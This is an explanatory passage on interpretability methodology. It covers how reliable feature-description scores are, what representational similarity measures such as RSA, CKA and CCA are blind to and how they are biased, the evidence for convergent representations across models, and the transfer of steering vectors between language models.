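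Near-ties explain much of the instability in the detection rankings. With ten passages of each kind, one more correct answer raises a feature's score by 0.05. The standard deviation of scores across features was only 0.05 to 0.06, so many features must have had the same score. A top-10 list therefore depends partly on how the software breaks ties.

The scores are also noisy. Only 18 percent of the variance in detection scores came from lasting differences between features, so scores from two draws have a correlation of about *r* = 0.18. If the scores are roughly normal, the chance that two features keep their order from one draw to the next is

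½ + arcsin(*r*)/π,

which is 56 percent, little better than a coin toss.

Rescaling scores with an increasing function keeps equal scores equal, but noise shifts each score separately. If three features have true scores of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.40, noise of 0.05 will hardly ever lift the third above the others, but it will often swap the first two. The stability of a top-10 list therefore depends on the gap between the tenth and eleventh scores, which is usually small when there are hundreds of candidates.

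Rewording the descriptions changed the rankings much less. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions but kept the same test passages, the top-10 lists for Apertus shared about nine features on both detection and simulation. Most of the instability seems to come from the passages. For one Pythia feature, five draws gave almost identical descriptions, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

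Averaging over more draws would make the scores more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, detection scores would need about 14 draws per feature in Pythia, and about 40 in Apertus, to reach a reliability of 0.75, which the paper counts as good. But even perfectly reliable scores wouldn't ensure that every feature in a top-10 list had a counterpart in a retrained SAE. If the ten features were typical of those in GPT-2, two or three would have none. Stable features tend to have better descriptions, so a list chosen by score would probably lose fewer.

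## Comparing whole representations: RSA, CKA and their invariances

Two networks trained from different seeds may not share any neuron, coordinate or SAE feature, but they can still arrange the same inputs in a similar way. Researchers measure this similarity by running both networks on the same examples and computing one score from the two sets of activations. Dozens of these scores exist, and they can differ widely for the same pair of networks because each is unaffected by a different set of changes to the activations.

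### Distances between items

Neuroscientists had this problem before AI researchers did. To compare a brain recording with a computer model unit by unit, they would have to know which unit of the model corresponds to which channel of the recording, and usually nobody does. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed a method that avoids the matching. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has three steps:

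1. Present the same items to both systems and record an activation for each item.
2. In each system, compute the dissimilarity between every pair of items. The resulting table is the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).
3. Correlate the entries of the two RDMs, usually by rank (Spearman correlation). Use each pair once and leave out the diagonal, which compares items with themselves.

*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used 24 objects, which form 276 pairs, to compare fMRI scans, EEG recordings and the layers of an image-recognition network. For a smaller example, a cat, a dog, a car and a truck form six pairs. If the distances between these pairs rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in one system and 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 in another, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 1 − (6 × 6)/(6 × 35) = 0.83.

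Rotating one system's axes doesn't change the result if the dissimilarity chosen in step 2 is unaffected by rotation, as Euclidean distance is. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, note that RSA often uses correlations between activations, which makes it sensitive to rotation. A correlation first subtracts the mean of each activation's entries, as LayerNorm does. The activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a correlation of −1. Flipping the sign of the first coordinate turns them into (−2, 1) and (−1, 2), which have a correlation of 1, although their cosine is still 0.8.

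Flipping the sign of a coordinate in a Llama model's residual stream, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. The flip can change an RDM built from correlations, but not one built from cosines or Euclidean distances.

### Dot products between items

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Let *X* be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each example and a column for each coordinate, after subtracting each column's mean. Let *Y* be the same table for a second model, which may have a different number of columns. Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks, is

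CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖*A*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *A*.

We get the same number if we write the dot products between all pairs of examples in each model, *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, as two lists and take the cosine between the lists. CKA is therefore closely related to RSA. The squared distance between two activations *a* and *b* is *a·a* + *b·b* − 2*a·b*, so a table of squared distances contains the same information as the centred dot products. The main differences are that CKA uses the values instead of their ranks and that it includes the diagonal.

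### One stretch, several scores

Suppose a model represents four examples as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A second model represents the examples the same way, except that its first feature is three times as large, giving (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1).

Dividing all the matrices by the number of examples leaves CKA unchanged. *X*ᵀ*X* then has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, *Y*ᵀ*X* has 3 and 1, and *Y*ᵀ*Y* has 9 and 1, with zeros elsewhere. So

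CKA = (9 + 1) / (√2 × √82) = 10/√164 = 0.78.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead chooses a weighted sum of coordinates in each model so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Here it can undo the stretch by giving the first feature a third of the weight, so both canonical correlations are 1.

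The table adds four other measures. Procrustes analysis rotates one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, and the score here is the correlation after that rotation. Linear regression predicts one model's activations from the other's, and its score is the share of variance explained. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which Cain used, is the average agreement between two lists of each example's closest neighbours, one from each set of activations.

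| Measure | Changes that don't affect the score | Differences that do | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distances, ranks) | rotation, uniform rescaling, shifting all activations together | a new order of the distances | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | the same three | unequal stretching, mostly of high-variance directions | 0.78 |
| Procrustes | the same three | unequal stretching, with less weight on high-variance directions than CKA | 0.89 |
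| Linear regression | any invertible linear map of the predicting model | target variance that the predictor can't reproduce | 1 |
| CCA | any invertible linear map of either model | directions in one model with no match in the other, however small their variance | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | rotation, uniform rescaling, anything that keeps the neighbour lists | changes in who is closest | none, since neighbours tie in the first model |

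These scores are all correct, but they differ in which changes they count as a difference between representations. A score of 0.78 is reasonable if a stretch counts as a difference, but the score should be 1 if the stretch is only a change of units. Cosines involve the same choice between two standards of equivalence. In the residual stream, CKA and Procrustes fit the stricter standard, and CCA fits the looser one, which allows extra linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues show that CCA is CKA computed after whitening both models, apart from a factor for their widths, so choosing between CCA and CKA also means choosing a metric.

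Someone who reports that two models have become "more similar" therefore needs to specify the measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes this point about claims of convergence, because a rise in one score doesn't imply that every aspect of the geometry has converged. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that none of the common measures suits activations on a strongly curved surface, where two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface.

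*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as perfectly similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. Perfect similarity therefore survives any reversible change, including nonlinear ones, which is a far wider range than CCA allows. Kornblith and colleagues had already objected to mutual information as a similarity measure for this reason. Some networks are reversible from the first layer to the last, so all their layers would count as the same representation, even though a class may be easy to read from the last layer but not from the first.

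### Why invariance to every linear map is too much

Kornblith and colleagues also argue that invariance to every invertible linear map makes a measure useless when examples are scarce. If one model represents two examples as (1, 0) and (0, 1), an invertible matrix can turn these into any other two activations that don't lie on one line through the origin. A measure that is invariant to all invertible matrices therefore can't distinguish this model from one that represents the examples as any other such pair.

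The same holds for *n* examples in a layer with at least *n* coordinates. If the activations are linearly independent, as they nearly always are, some invertible matrix turns one model's activations into the other's. Both models must then get the same score when we compare them with any third model, even if one has random weights. With 21 words and 4,096 coordinates, CCA would find a perfect match between any two language models.

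One remedy is to use many more examples than coordinates. Another is SVCCA, a version of CCA that first discards the low-variance components. A third is to penalise large weights in the CCA fit, which moves the result towards CKA. The last two work by giving up some of CCA's invariance.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer architecture but different random seeds. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another and checked whether it was at the same depth. It was 99.3 percent of the time with linear CKA and 45.4 percent with linear regression. The versions of CCA scored between 1.4 and 15.1 percent, and guessing would score roughly 10 percent.

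This is strong evidence that CKA can detect something these networks share across seeds. It doesn't show that CCA fails in general. On transformer encoders, all the measures did reasonably well at the same task, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

The test also favours measures that emphasise high-variance directions, because the networks shared those directions. In the last hidden layer, the shared space had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Kornblith and colleagues see the emphasis on high variance as an advantage, since gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first and networks with different seeds have similar large components. Someone looking for a rare concept that accounts for little variance might prefer a measure without this emphasis.

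### What the scores imply for linear probes

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA both measure how well linear readouts from two models agree. For a given target, meaning one number for each example, a linear readout is fitted on each model, and agreement is the dot product between the two readouts' predictions. Averaging this over random targets and normalising the result gives CKA or CCA, depending on the penalty used to fit the readouts.

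Penalizing the size of the weights gives CKA. Each weight is then proportional to the covariance between its coordinate and the target, so for two classes of equal size the weights are proportional to the difference between the class means. Penalizing the size of the scores gives CCA, and the weights are then those of a least-squares probe. CKA therefore compares the two models' scores when the weights are patterns, and CCA compares them when the weights are filters.

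We can check this with the stretched feature. Let the target be the sum of the two original features, *f*₁ + *f*₂. The difference-of-means kind of readout gives scores of *f*₁ + *f*₂ in the first model. In the second model, the first feature is 3*f*₁ and gets a weight of 3, so the scores are 9*f*₁ + *f*₂. The correlation between the two sets of scores is (9 + 1)/(√2 × √82) = 0.78, the same as the CKA. Least-squares readouts recover *f*₁ + *f*₂ exactly in both models, so their scores have a correlation of 1.

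The average is over random targets, most of which assign arbitrary numbers to the examples and don't correspond to any concept. A high CKA therefore doesn't guarantee that probes for a concept such as sentiment agree across two models. Harvey and colleagues give formulas for the targets on which the two models agree most and least. They also suggest that comparing the models on one chosen target could help test a specific hypothesis. For a claim about sentiment, that comparison would be more relevant than CKA.

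They also prove that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between the two models' readouts. The reverse can fail when the models differ along many dimensions, so Procrustes is the stricter measure. Neither result shows whether a network uses the information a probe can read from it.

### Dominant dimensions and outlying points

CKA weights each direction by its variance in both models, so a few large directions can determine the score. Suppose two models each have 100 uncorrelated features. They share one feature, with a variance of 30, and their other 99 features have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. With plenty of examples, their CKA is

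30² / (30² + 99) = 0.90.

The shared feature accounts for 23 percent of each model's variance, and a probe could not recover any of one model's other 99 features from the other model. The two models have a Procrustes correlation of 0.23 and an average squared canonical correlation of 0.01. In a language model, a large dimension that tracks word frequency could have this effect, even after centring.

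Conversely, a low CKA can hide almost complete agreement. Murphy and colleagues summarise work by Davari and colleagues, who found that moving a subset of the examples changes CKA strongly and that one can alter the score without altering what the network does. For example, take a model with 100 uncorrelated features of variance 1 and copy it, adding one feature that is 100 for one percent of the examples and 0 for the rest. The extra feature has a variance of 99, and the CKA between the original and the copy is

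100 / (√100 × √(100 + 99²)) = 0.10.

A classifier that gives the extra feature a weight of zero makes the same predictions from both models. Linear regression can also predict the original perfectly from the copy. Plotting the variance along each principal component or recomputing the score without the most extreme examples would reveal both problems.

### Too few examples

Uncorrected CKA is high even for unrelated models when the examples are few. Murphy and colleagues give an approximate formula for random activations. If both models have *p* coordinates and there are *n* examples, it reduces to

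CKA ≈ *p* / (*p* + *n* + 1).

Two unrelated random representations with 4,096 coordinates have an expected CKA score of 0.93 when compared on 300 sentences, and 0.29 on 10,000. The inflation is usually smaller for trained models, because their activations vary mostly along fewer directions than random ones do. Even so, a score of 0.9 from a few hundred sentences may be weak evidence that two representations are similar.

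The diagonal causes the problem. In a wide layer, an activation's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with unrelated activations, so both tables of dot products have large diagonals and small entries elsewhere, and they look alike whatever the models represent. A corrected version, debiased CKA, removes the diagonal and adjusts the rest of the calculation. It is close to zero for unrelated activations and can be slightly negative. RSA avoids this bias because it never uses the diagonal.

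Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with people's fMRI responses to 720 pictures, then shuffled the responses so that they no longer matched the pictures. Uncorrected CKA rose from layer to layer with both the correct and shuffled pairings, and was only slightly higher with the correct one. Without the shuffled control, this rise could have been taken as evidence that later layers resemble the visual cortex more. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled pairing and slightly positive for the correct one. In a similar test with MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields, debiased CKA was about zero for both.

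Debiased CKA is still not exactly unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. For small samples, they recommend the squared distance between the two models' centred tables of dot products, which has an unbiased estimator. Unlike CKA, this distance changes if one model's activations all double in size.

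The proof also covers studies that record only some of a system's neurons. Comparing a neuron with itself inflates the score just as comparing an example with itself does, so the estimator leaves out both kinds of pair. With *M* examples and *N* recorded neurons per system, the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times 1/*M* + 1/*N*. With 100 examples and 100 neurons, this sum is 0.02. Increasing only the examples to 10,000 reduces it to about 0.01, while increasing both to 1,000 reduces it to 0.002. Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings from two monkeys. Researchers can read every coordinate of a language model, so the number of examples is usually their only limit.

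### Rescaled distances and misleading p-values

Some researchers try to correct an RDM for anisotropy after computing it. Jeong first did this by subtracting a baseline from each model's RDM and dividing by the standard deviation of its entries, then proved that the correction can't change the Spearman or Pearson correlation between two models' RDMs. It replaces every dissimilarity *d* with (*d* − *a*)/*b*, where *b* is positive and *a* and *b* can differ between models. This preserves the order of the entries, and therefore the Spearman correlation. The Pearson correlation also stays the same, because the correction divides both the covariance of the two RDMs and the product of their standard deviations by *b*₁*b*₂.

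Changing the result requires correcting the activations before computing the distances, for instance by removing their largest shared directions. Jeong also lists nonlinear changes to the RDM, but these affect a Spearman correlation only if they alter the order of the entries, so taking logarithms or square roots would not change it. Jeong recommends reporting the raw correlation together with each model's anisotropy and treating comparisons as unreliable when anisotropy exceeds about 0.95.

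The entries of an RDM aren't independent, because each item contributes to many of them. With 21 items there are 210 pairs, and each item appears in 20 of them. Jeong therefore doesn't give a p-value for a correlation of 0.813 between two models, although a figure title in the same paper gives one of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹, which treats the pairs as independent observations.

Such a p-value can be far too small. Suppose one item, the same in both models, is far from all the others, and the remaining 190 distances are unrelated across the models. The 20 largest distances in both RDMs then involve that item, which gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.26. The usual formula for 210 independent observations gives a p-value below 0.001. But if we shuffle the item labels in one model, the two outlying items will coincide in about one of every 21 shuffles, so a correlation this large is much less surprising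 than the formula implies. Shuffling the item labels many times and recomputing the correlation each time gives a valid test of whether the two RDMs are related at all.

### Equal scores from different features

Two systems can have identical RDMs even though they represent different things. In a set of pictures where every red object is round and every blue one is square, one system might represent only colour and another only shape. Each puts the red, round objects at one point and the blue, square ones at another, so RSA and CKA both give 1.

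Adding red squares and blue circles shows that the systems differ. With one picture of each of the four kinds, the CKA is 0 and the RSA correlation is −0.5. A similarity score therefore depends on the items as well as the two models, and it supports a claim about shared features only if the items vary those features separately.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) included a test of this kind in *ReSi*, their benchmark of 24 similarity measures. They added an artificial cue to the training data, which matched the correct label always, sometimes or no more often than chance. They trained five models at each level of cue reliability and compared their last hidden layers on test examples with random cues. A measure that detects reliance on the cue should be higher for two models from the same level than for two from different levels. Perfect separation scores 1, and guessing would score at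 most about 0.29.

Another test checked whether, among ten models that differed only in their random seeds, pairs with more similar representations also made more similar predictions. The table shows selected results for BERT, a language model, on film-review sentences and for ResNet18, an image classifier. The last two columns are rank correlations.

| Measure | Cue, BERT | Cue, ResNet18 | Predictions, BERT | Predictions, ResNet18 |
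|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| RSA | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Procrustes | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Linear regression | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.32 | 0.99 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

All six measures separated the ResNet18 models almost perfectly by their use of the cue, but none reliably separated the BERT models, and CKA did not do much better than chance on them. A high CKA between two fine-tuned BERT models is therefore weak evidence that they rely on the same features. None of the measures closely tracked the models' predictions.

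No single measure is best in general. Averaged over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Scaling the activations before comparing them can also change the result. Klabunde and colleagues included two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale each model's activations to the same overall size. In a test of whether a measure can distinguish BERT models trained on correct labels from those trained on random labels, Procrustes scored 0.49 with scaling and 0.86 without it. Much of the difference between the two groups of models was apparently in the size of their activations, which scaling removes.

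In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well four measures could be used to distinguish families of vision models. They compared 35 models, grouped by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each measure, they calculated the gap between average similarity within families and average similarity between families, then divided it by the typical spread of the scores. This ratio was 3.95 for RSA, 3.59 for soft matching (which pairs up individual units), 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for linear regression. RSA had not stood out in Klabunde and colleagues' benchmark, so a measure that separates architectures well may not be the best for other differences.

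Wu and colleagues conclude that measures separate model families better when they allow fewer transformations. The order of soft matching, Procrustes and regression fits this conclusion, but RSA ranks first even though it allows every rotation, as Procrustes does. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the test assumes models from one family should resemble each other more than models from different families. If two architectures learned the same representation, a measure that detected this would score lower.

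## How much structure different models share

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on one similarity structure, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know objects only by their shadows. On this view, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog are shadows of the same thing, so good models of photographs and good models of text should arrange dogs, cats and cars in similar ways. If so, a neighbour list or clustering found in one strong model should also hold in others.

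Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each image and its caption, they counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Both this overlap and CKA were higher for more capable language models.

### Measuring similarity beyond chance

A high CKA score between two large models may be weak evidence that they share structure. The ratio of coordinates to examples reached 8 in this set of models, and at that ratio unrelated random activations would have an uncorrected CKA of about 0.89.

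Deeper models can also appear more similar by chance. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768 scores, while two 10-layer models give 100, and the highest of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100.

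Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both problems with permutation calibration:

1. Compute the score *s* with every image matched to its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions and recompute the score. Each model's activations stay the same, but any correspondence between the models is lost.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 200.
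4. Sort the real score and the shuffled ones together, and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold *t*. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
5. Report (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), or zero if *s* is below *t*.

For example, a score of 0.44 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14/0.70 = 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1.

If the reported score is the highest over all layer pairs, the threshold has to be based on the highest score from each shuffle, with the same shuffle applied to every layer of the language model. Setting a separate 5 percent threshold for each layer pair and then picking the best pair would not be enough, because about 38 of 768 unrelated pairs would pass by chance. The method also assumes that items are interchangeable, so if they come in groups, such as several images from one article, the shuffles have to take the groups into account.

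Neighbour overlap needs much less correction. If two models are unrelated, each of an item's ten neighbours in one model has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among its ten neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is about 1 percent however many coordinates the models have.

### Shared neighbours, different distances

Gröger and colleagues recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between the score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the convergence in global measures largely disappears, although a correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero.

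Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to items that are close together, and found no agreement between models after calibration. The models' representations became more similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic representation hypothesis because two models with identical distances must have identical neighbours, but not the reverse.

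The overlap between models can grow with model size and still be small. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that in a set of 256 captioned photographs, the median vision model and language model shared 9.1 percent of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 3.9 percent expected by chance. In a set of 16,384, they shared 0.85 percent, compared with 0.06 percent by chance.

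In a larger set, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so matching them requires finer distinctions. The overlap can therefore fall even if the models don't disagree more. When the researchers increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set, the overlap was nearly stable. For two copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds, the overlap hardly changed with set size even at ten neighbours. Vision and language models therefore seem to share coarse groupings, while two runs of one model also share fine ones.

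### Is the agreement only local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA covers all pairs of items and depends on how far apart they are. Comparing the two measures therefore can't show which of these differences matters.

The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the items into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total link length, then scores each pair of models by the share of links their trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. The paper concludes that models converge in which items are related, both locally and globally.

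It then added distances to both measures. A shared neighbour or link whose lengths in the two models are *a* and *b*, after rescaling, counted for only

exp(−|log *a* − log *b*| / *τ*),

where a smaller *τ* demands closer agreement. At *τ* = 1, the local and global scores kept 86 and 83 percent of their original values. At *τ* = 0.1 they kept 39 and 35 percent, and at *τ* = 0.01 about 6 percent each.

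Much of this drop comes from the formula. A 10 percent mismatch in length gets a weight of 0.39 at *τ* = 0.1 and almost zero at *τ* = 0.01, so the strict settings give almost no weight to distances that many people would call similar. The growth with model size also flattened at both scales as *τ* fell, which is better evidence than the drop itself.

The minimum spanning tree captures less global structure than it appears to, because it must include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, we could add it, remove a longer link at the same item, and get a shorter tree. For a cat, a dog, a car and a truck, the tree might link the cat to the dog, the car to the truck, and one animal to one vehicle, with only the last link joining items that aren't nearest neighbours.

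Shi, Han and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models shared. In at least 93 percent of model pairs, there were more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance. But for BLOOMZ, a family of language models, it was unclear whether larger models shared more of these remaining links. There is good evidence that models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but not yet that they share more of it as they get larger.

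The distances might also differ in a harmless way. If one model's distances were the square roots of another's, the ranking of distances would be the same in both. Shi, Han and colleagues prove that two common training objectives would produce this kind of difference in an idealised model with enough data. They then tested this on real vision and language models by fitting one model's squared distances to the other's. In the median pair, the best increasing function explained at most an extra 0.12 percent of the discrepancy compared with a straight line. The distances in these models therefore differ mainly by scatter, which no change of scale can remove.

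### How calibration can remove a trend

Shi, Han and colleagues also question whether width explains the original CKA trend. They show that the average CKA after shuffling is

√(*P*₁*P*₂) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of items and *P* is a layer's effective dimension, the squared sum of its variances divided by the sum of their squares. A layer that varies equally along 20 directions has *P* = 20, whether it has 100 coordinates or 4,096. With 1,024 items, two such layers have a chance level of 0.02, and two layers with *P* = 400 have one of 0.39.

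Calibrating the highest score over layers can reverse the order of two models, because the highest real score and the highest chance score may come from different layers. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.30 and the highest chance level across its layers is 0.10. Its calibrated score is 0.20/0.90 = 0.22. In a larger model, the best layer scores 0.40, but another layer has a chance level of 0.30, so the calibrated score is 0.10/0.70 = 0.14. The larger model now scores lower, even if its best layer's own chance level is still 0.10.

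The threshold closely followed the highest chance level in four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and model size in each family, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Highest CKA, uncalibrated | Highest CKA, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

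The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the trend would also weaken in Pythia, but it did not. This still fits their explanation, because Pythia's raw scores grew about four times as fast as the threshold. When they instead calibrated CKA at a layer chosen in advance, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its sign in all four families.

LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each contributed only three model sizes, too few for a significant trend. Calibrating every layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to another of the researchers' predictions, so the order of the two steps is not the whole explanation.

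Preprocessing had an even larger effect. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activation values before scaling every vector to the same length. At BLOOMZ's middle layer, this gave size trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the chance level. With scaling alone, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbour trend, which held up well under calibration, therefore depends on limiting extreme values, probably because a few very large coordinates otherwise dominate the distances.

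All three papers accept that vision and language models share neighbours beyond chance. They disagree about the following points.

| Question | Gröger and colleagues | *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* | Shi, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does global structure converge? | little evidence after calibration | yes for which items are linked, much less for distances | still open |
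| Why does CKA lose its trend? | width and depth had inflated it | CKA depends on distances, which converge less | the calibration threshold can grow faster than the score |
| What does the spanning tree add? | not tested | convergence beyond neighbours | mostly nearest neighbours again |

Part of this dispute doesn't apply to debiased CKA, because its chance level is zero at every layer. Calibration changed its trends with model size by at most 0.06 in all four families. Debiased CKA doesn't solve the preprocessing problem, so claims of convergence still need checking with more than one way of preparing the activations.

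### Personality traits in four models

Interpretability researchers more often want to know whether a small set of concept vectors keeps the same arrangement across models. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. Each model's five vectors have ten pairwise cosines, and the correlation of these cosines between pairs of models ranged from 0.898 to 0.986.

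Individual cosines varied considerably between models. The cosine between openness and extraversion was 0.47 in Llama, 0.19 in Gemma and 0.53 in the larger Qwen model. The lists of cosines can still correlate highly, because the correlation depends on the overall pattern.

The correlations also depend on whether one trait is named for its high end, neuroticism, or its low end, which psychologists call emotional stability. Using the low end reverses the vector and changes the sign of four cosines, but adds no information about the models. If we recompute the correlations from the published cosines with this vector reversed, they range from 0.49 to 0.90, and the correlation between Llama and Gemma falls from 0.90 to 0.66.

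The original correlations were high mainly because neuroticism's cosines were mostly negative and the others were all positive. A simpler claim survives the renaming, which is that in all four models the socially desirable ends of the five traits have positive cosines with one another, apart from one value in Gemma that is almost exactly zero.

Li and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, calculated as if the ten cosines were independent. Five trait names can be arranged in only 120 ways, so a valid test that shuffles the names could not give a p-value below 0.008.

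### The Assistant Axis

A larger set of items gives stronger evidence. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for every role. The researchers discarded answers that didn't fit the role, averaged the activations over the rest, and applied principal component analysis to the resulting role vectors.

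Researchers compared components across models by calculating the cosine between each role vector and a component, then correlating these cosines between models. For the leading component, every pair of models had a correlation above 0.92. This component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant.

The models agreed less on later components. For the second component, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, the correlation was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component was almost unrelated to theirs.

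The models' default assistant persona was close to one end of the leading component and nearer the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading component in all three models. Lu and colleagues recommend using this definition, rather than the leading component, for other models because their leading component may differ.

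The choice of roles also affects which component comes first. The list contained both office jobs and supernatural beings, so a large difference between them is unsurprising. With only office jobs, another contrast might have come first. The agreement across models is still informative, because the same list was used for all three models and each could have ordered the roles differently.

The researchers found nearly identical components in the base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant. They take this as a sign that the components come from pretraining. However, they ran the base model on answers that the assistant version had written, so some of the similarity may come from the text.

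### Moving a steering vector to another model

If two models represent a concept in corresponding ways, a steering vector from one should work in the other after a suitable change of coordinates. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They ran the same texts through a source model and a target model and recorded the activations as matrices *X* and *Y*, with one row per text. They then used least squares to fit a matrix *T* so that *XT* approximates *Y*, multiplied the source's steering vector by *T*, and added the result to the target's activations.

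The mapped vectors worked about as well as the target model's own vectors when *T* was fitted on texts about the same concept. On a scale from 0 to 10, the happiness of Llama2's answers was 5.56 without steering, 8.52 with its own vector, 9.16 with a vector mapped from Qwen2, and 8.92 with one mapped from Llama3.1.

This success was nearly guaranteed. The concepts had between 128 and 1,000 examples each, while the models have 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates. With fewer texts than coordinates, least squares can usually fit every text exactly, so that *XT* = *Y*. A steering vector that averages differences between activations is a weighted sum of the rows of *X*, which we can write as *aX*. The mapped vector is then

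*aXT* = *aY*,

which is the same weighted sum of the target's activations, or in other words the target's own steering vector.

In that case, the source model would hardly matter. Even one with random weights would work, as long as its activations for the texts were linearly independent. The results fit this explanation. For "corrigibility", a willingness to accept correction, Llama2 gave the matching answer a probability of 91.20 percent with its own vector, 91.36 percent with Qwen2's and 91.41 percent with Llama3.1's. For happiness, Huang and colleagues used the leading principal component of the differences instead of their average, so the mapped vector is a weighted sum of the target model's own differences but not exactly its own steering vector.

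A fairer test is to fit *T* on texts about one concept and use it to move the vector for another. With maps fitted this way, happiness ratings rose in all six combinations of source and target, by 0.06 to 3.60 points. The average gain was 1.33 points, compared with 3.14 for the targets' own vectors. The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand, which may have inflated some of the gains.

We would expect only partial transfer from a map fitted on so few texts. This least-squares map sends any direction perpendicular to all the source activations to zero, so it can carry over only the part of the happiness vector that lies in the space those activations span.

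| How *T* is fitted | What success would show |
|---|---|
| on a few texts about the same concept | very little, since *T* can reproduce the target's own vector |
| on a few texts about another concept | some linear correspondence beyond the fitted texts |
| on many more texts than coordinates, then tested on new concepts | a linear correspondence that covers much of the space |
| the same, with *T* restricted to rotations and one overall scale | similar angles and relative distances as well |

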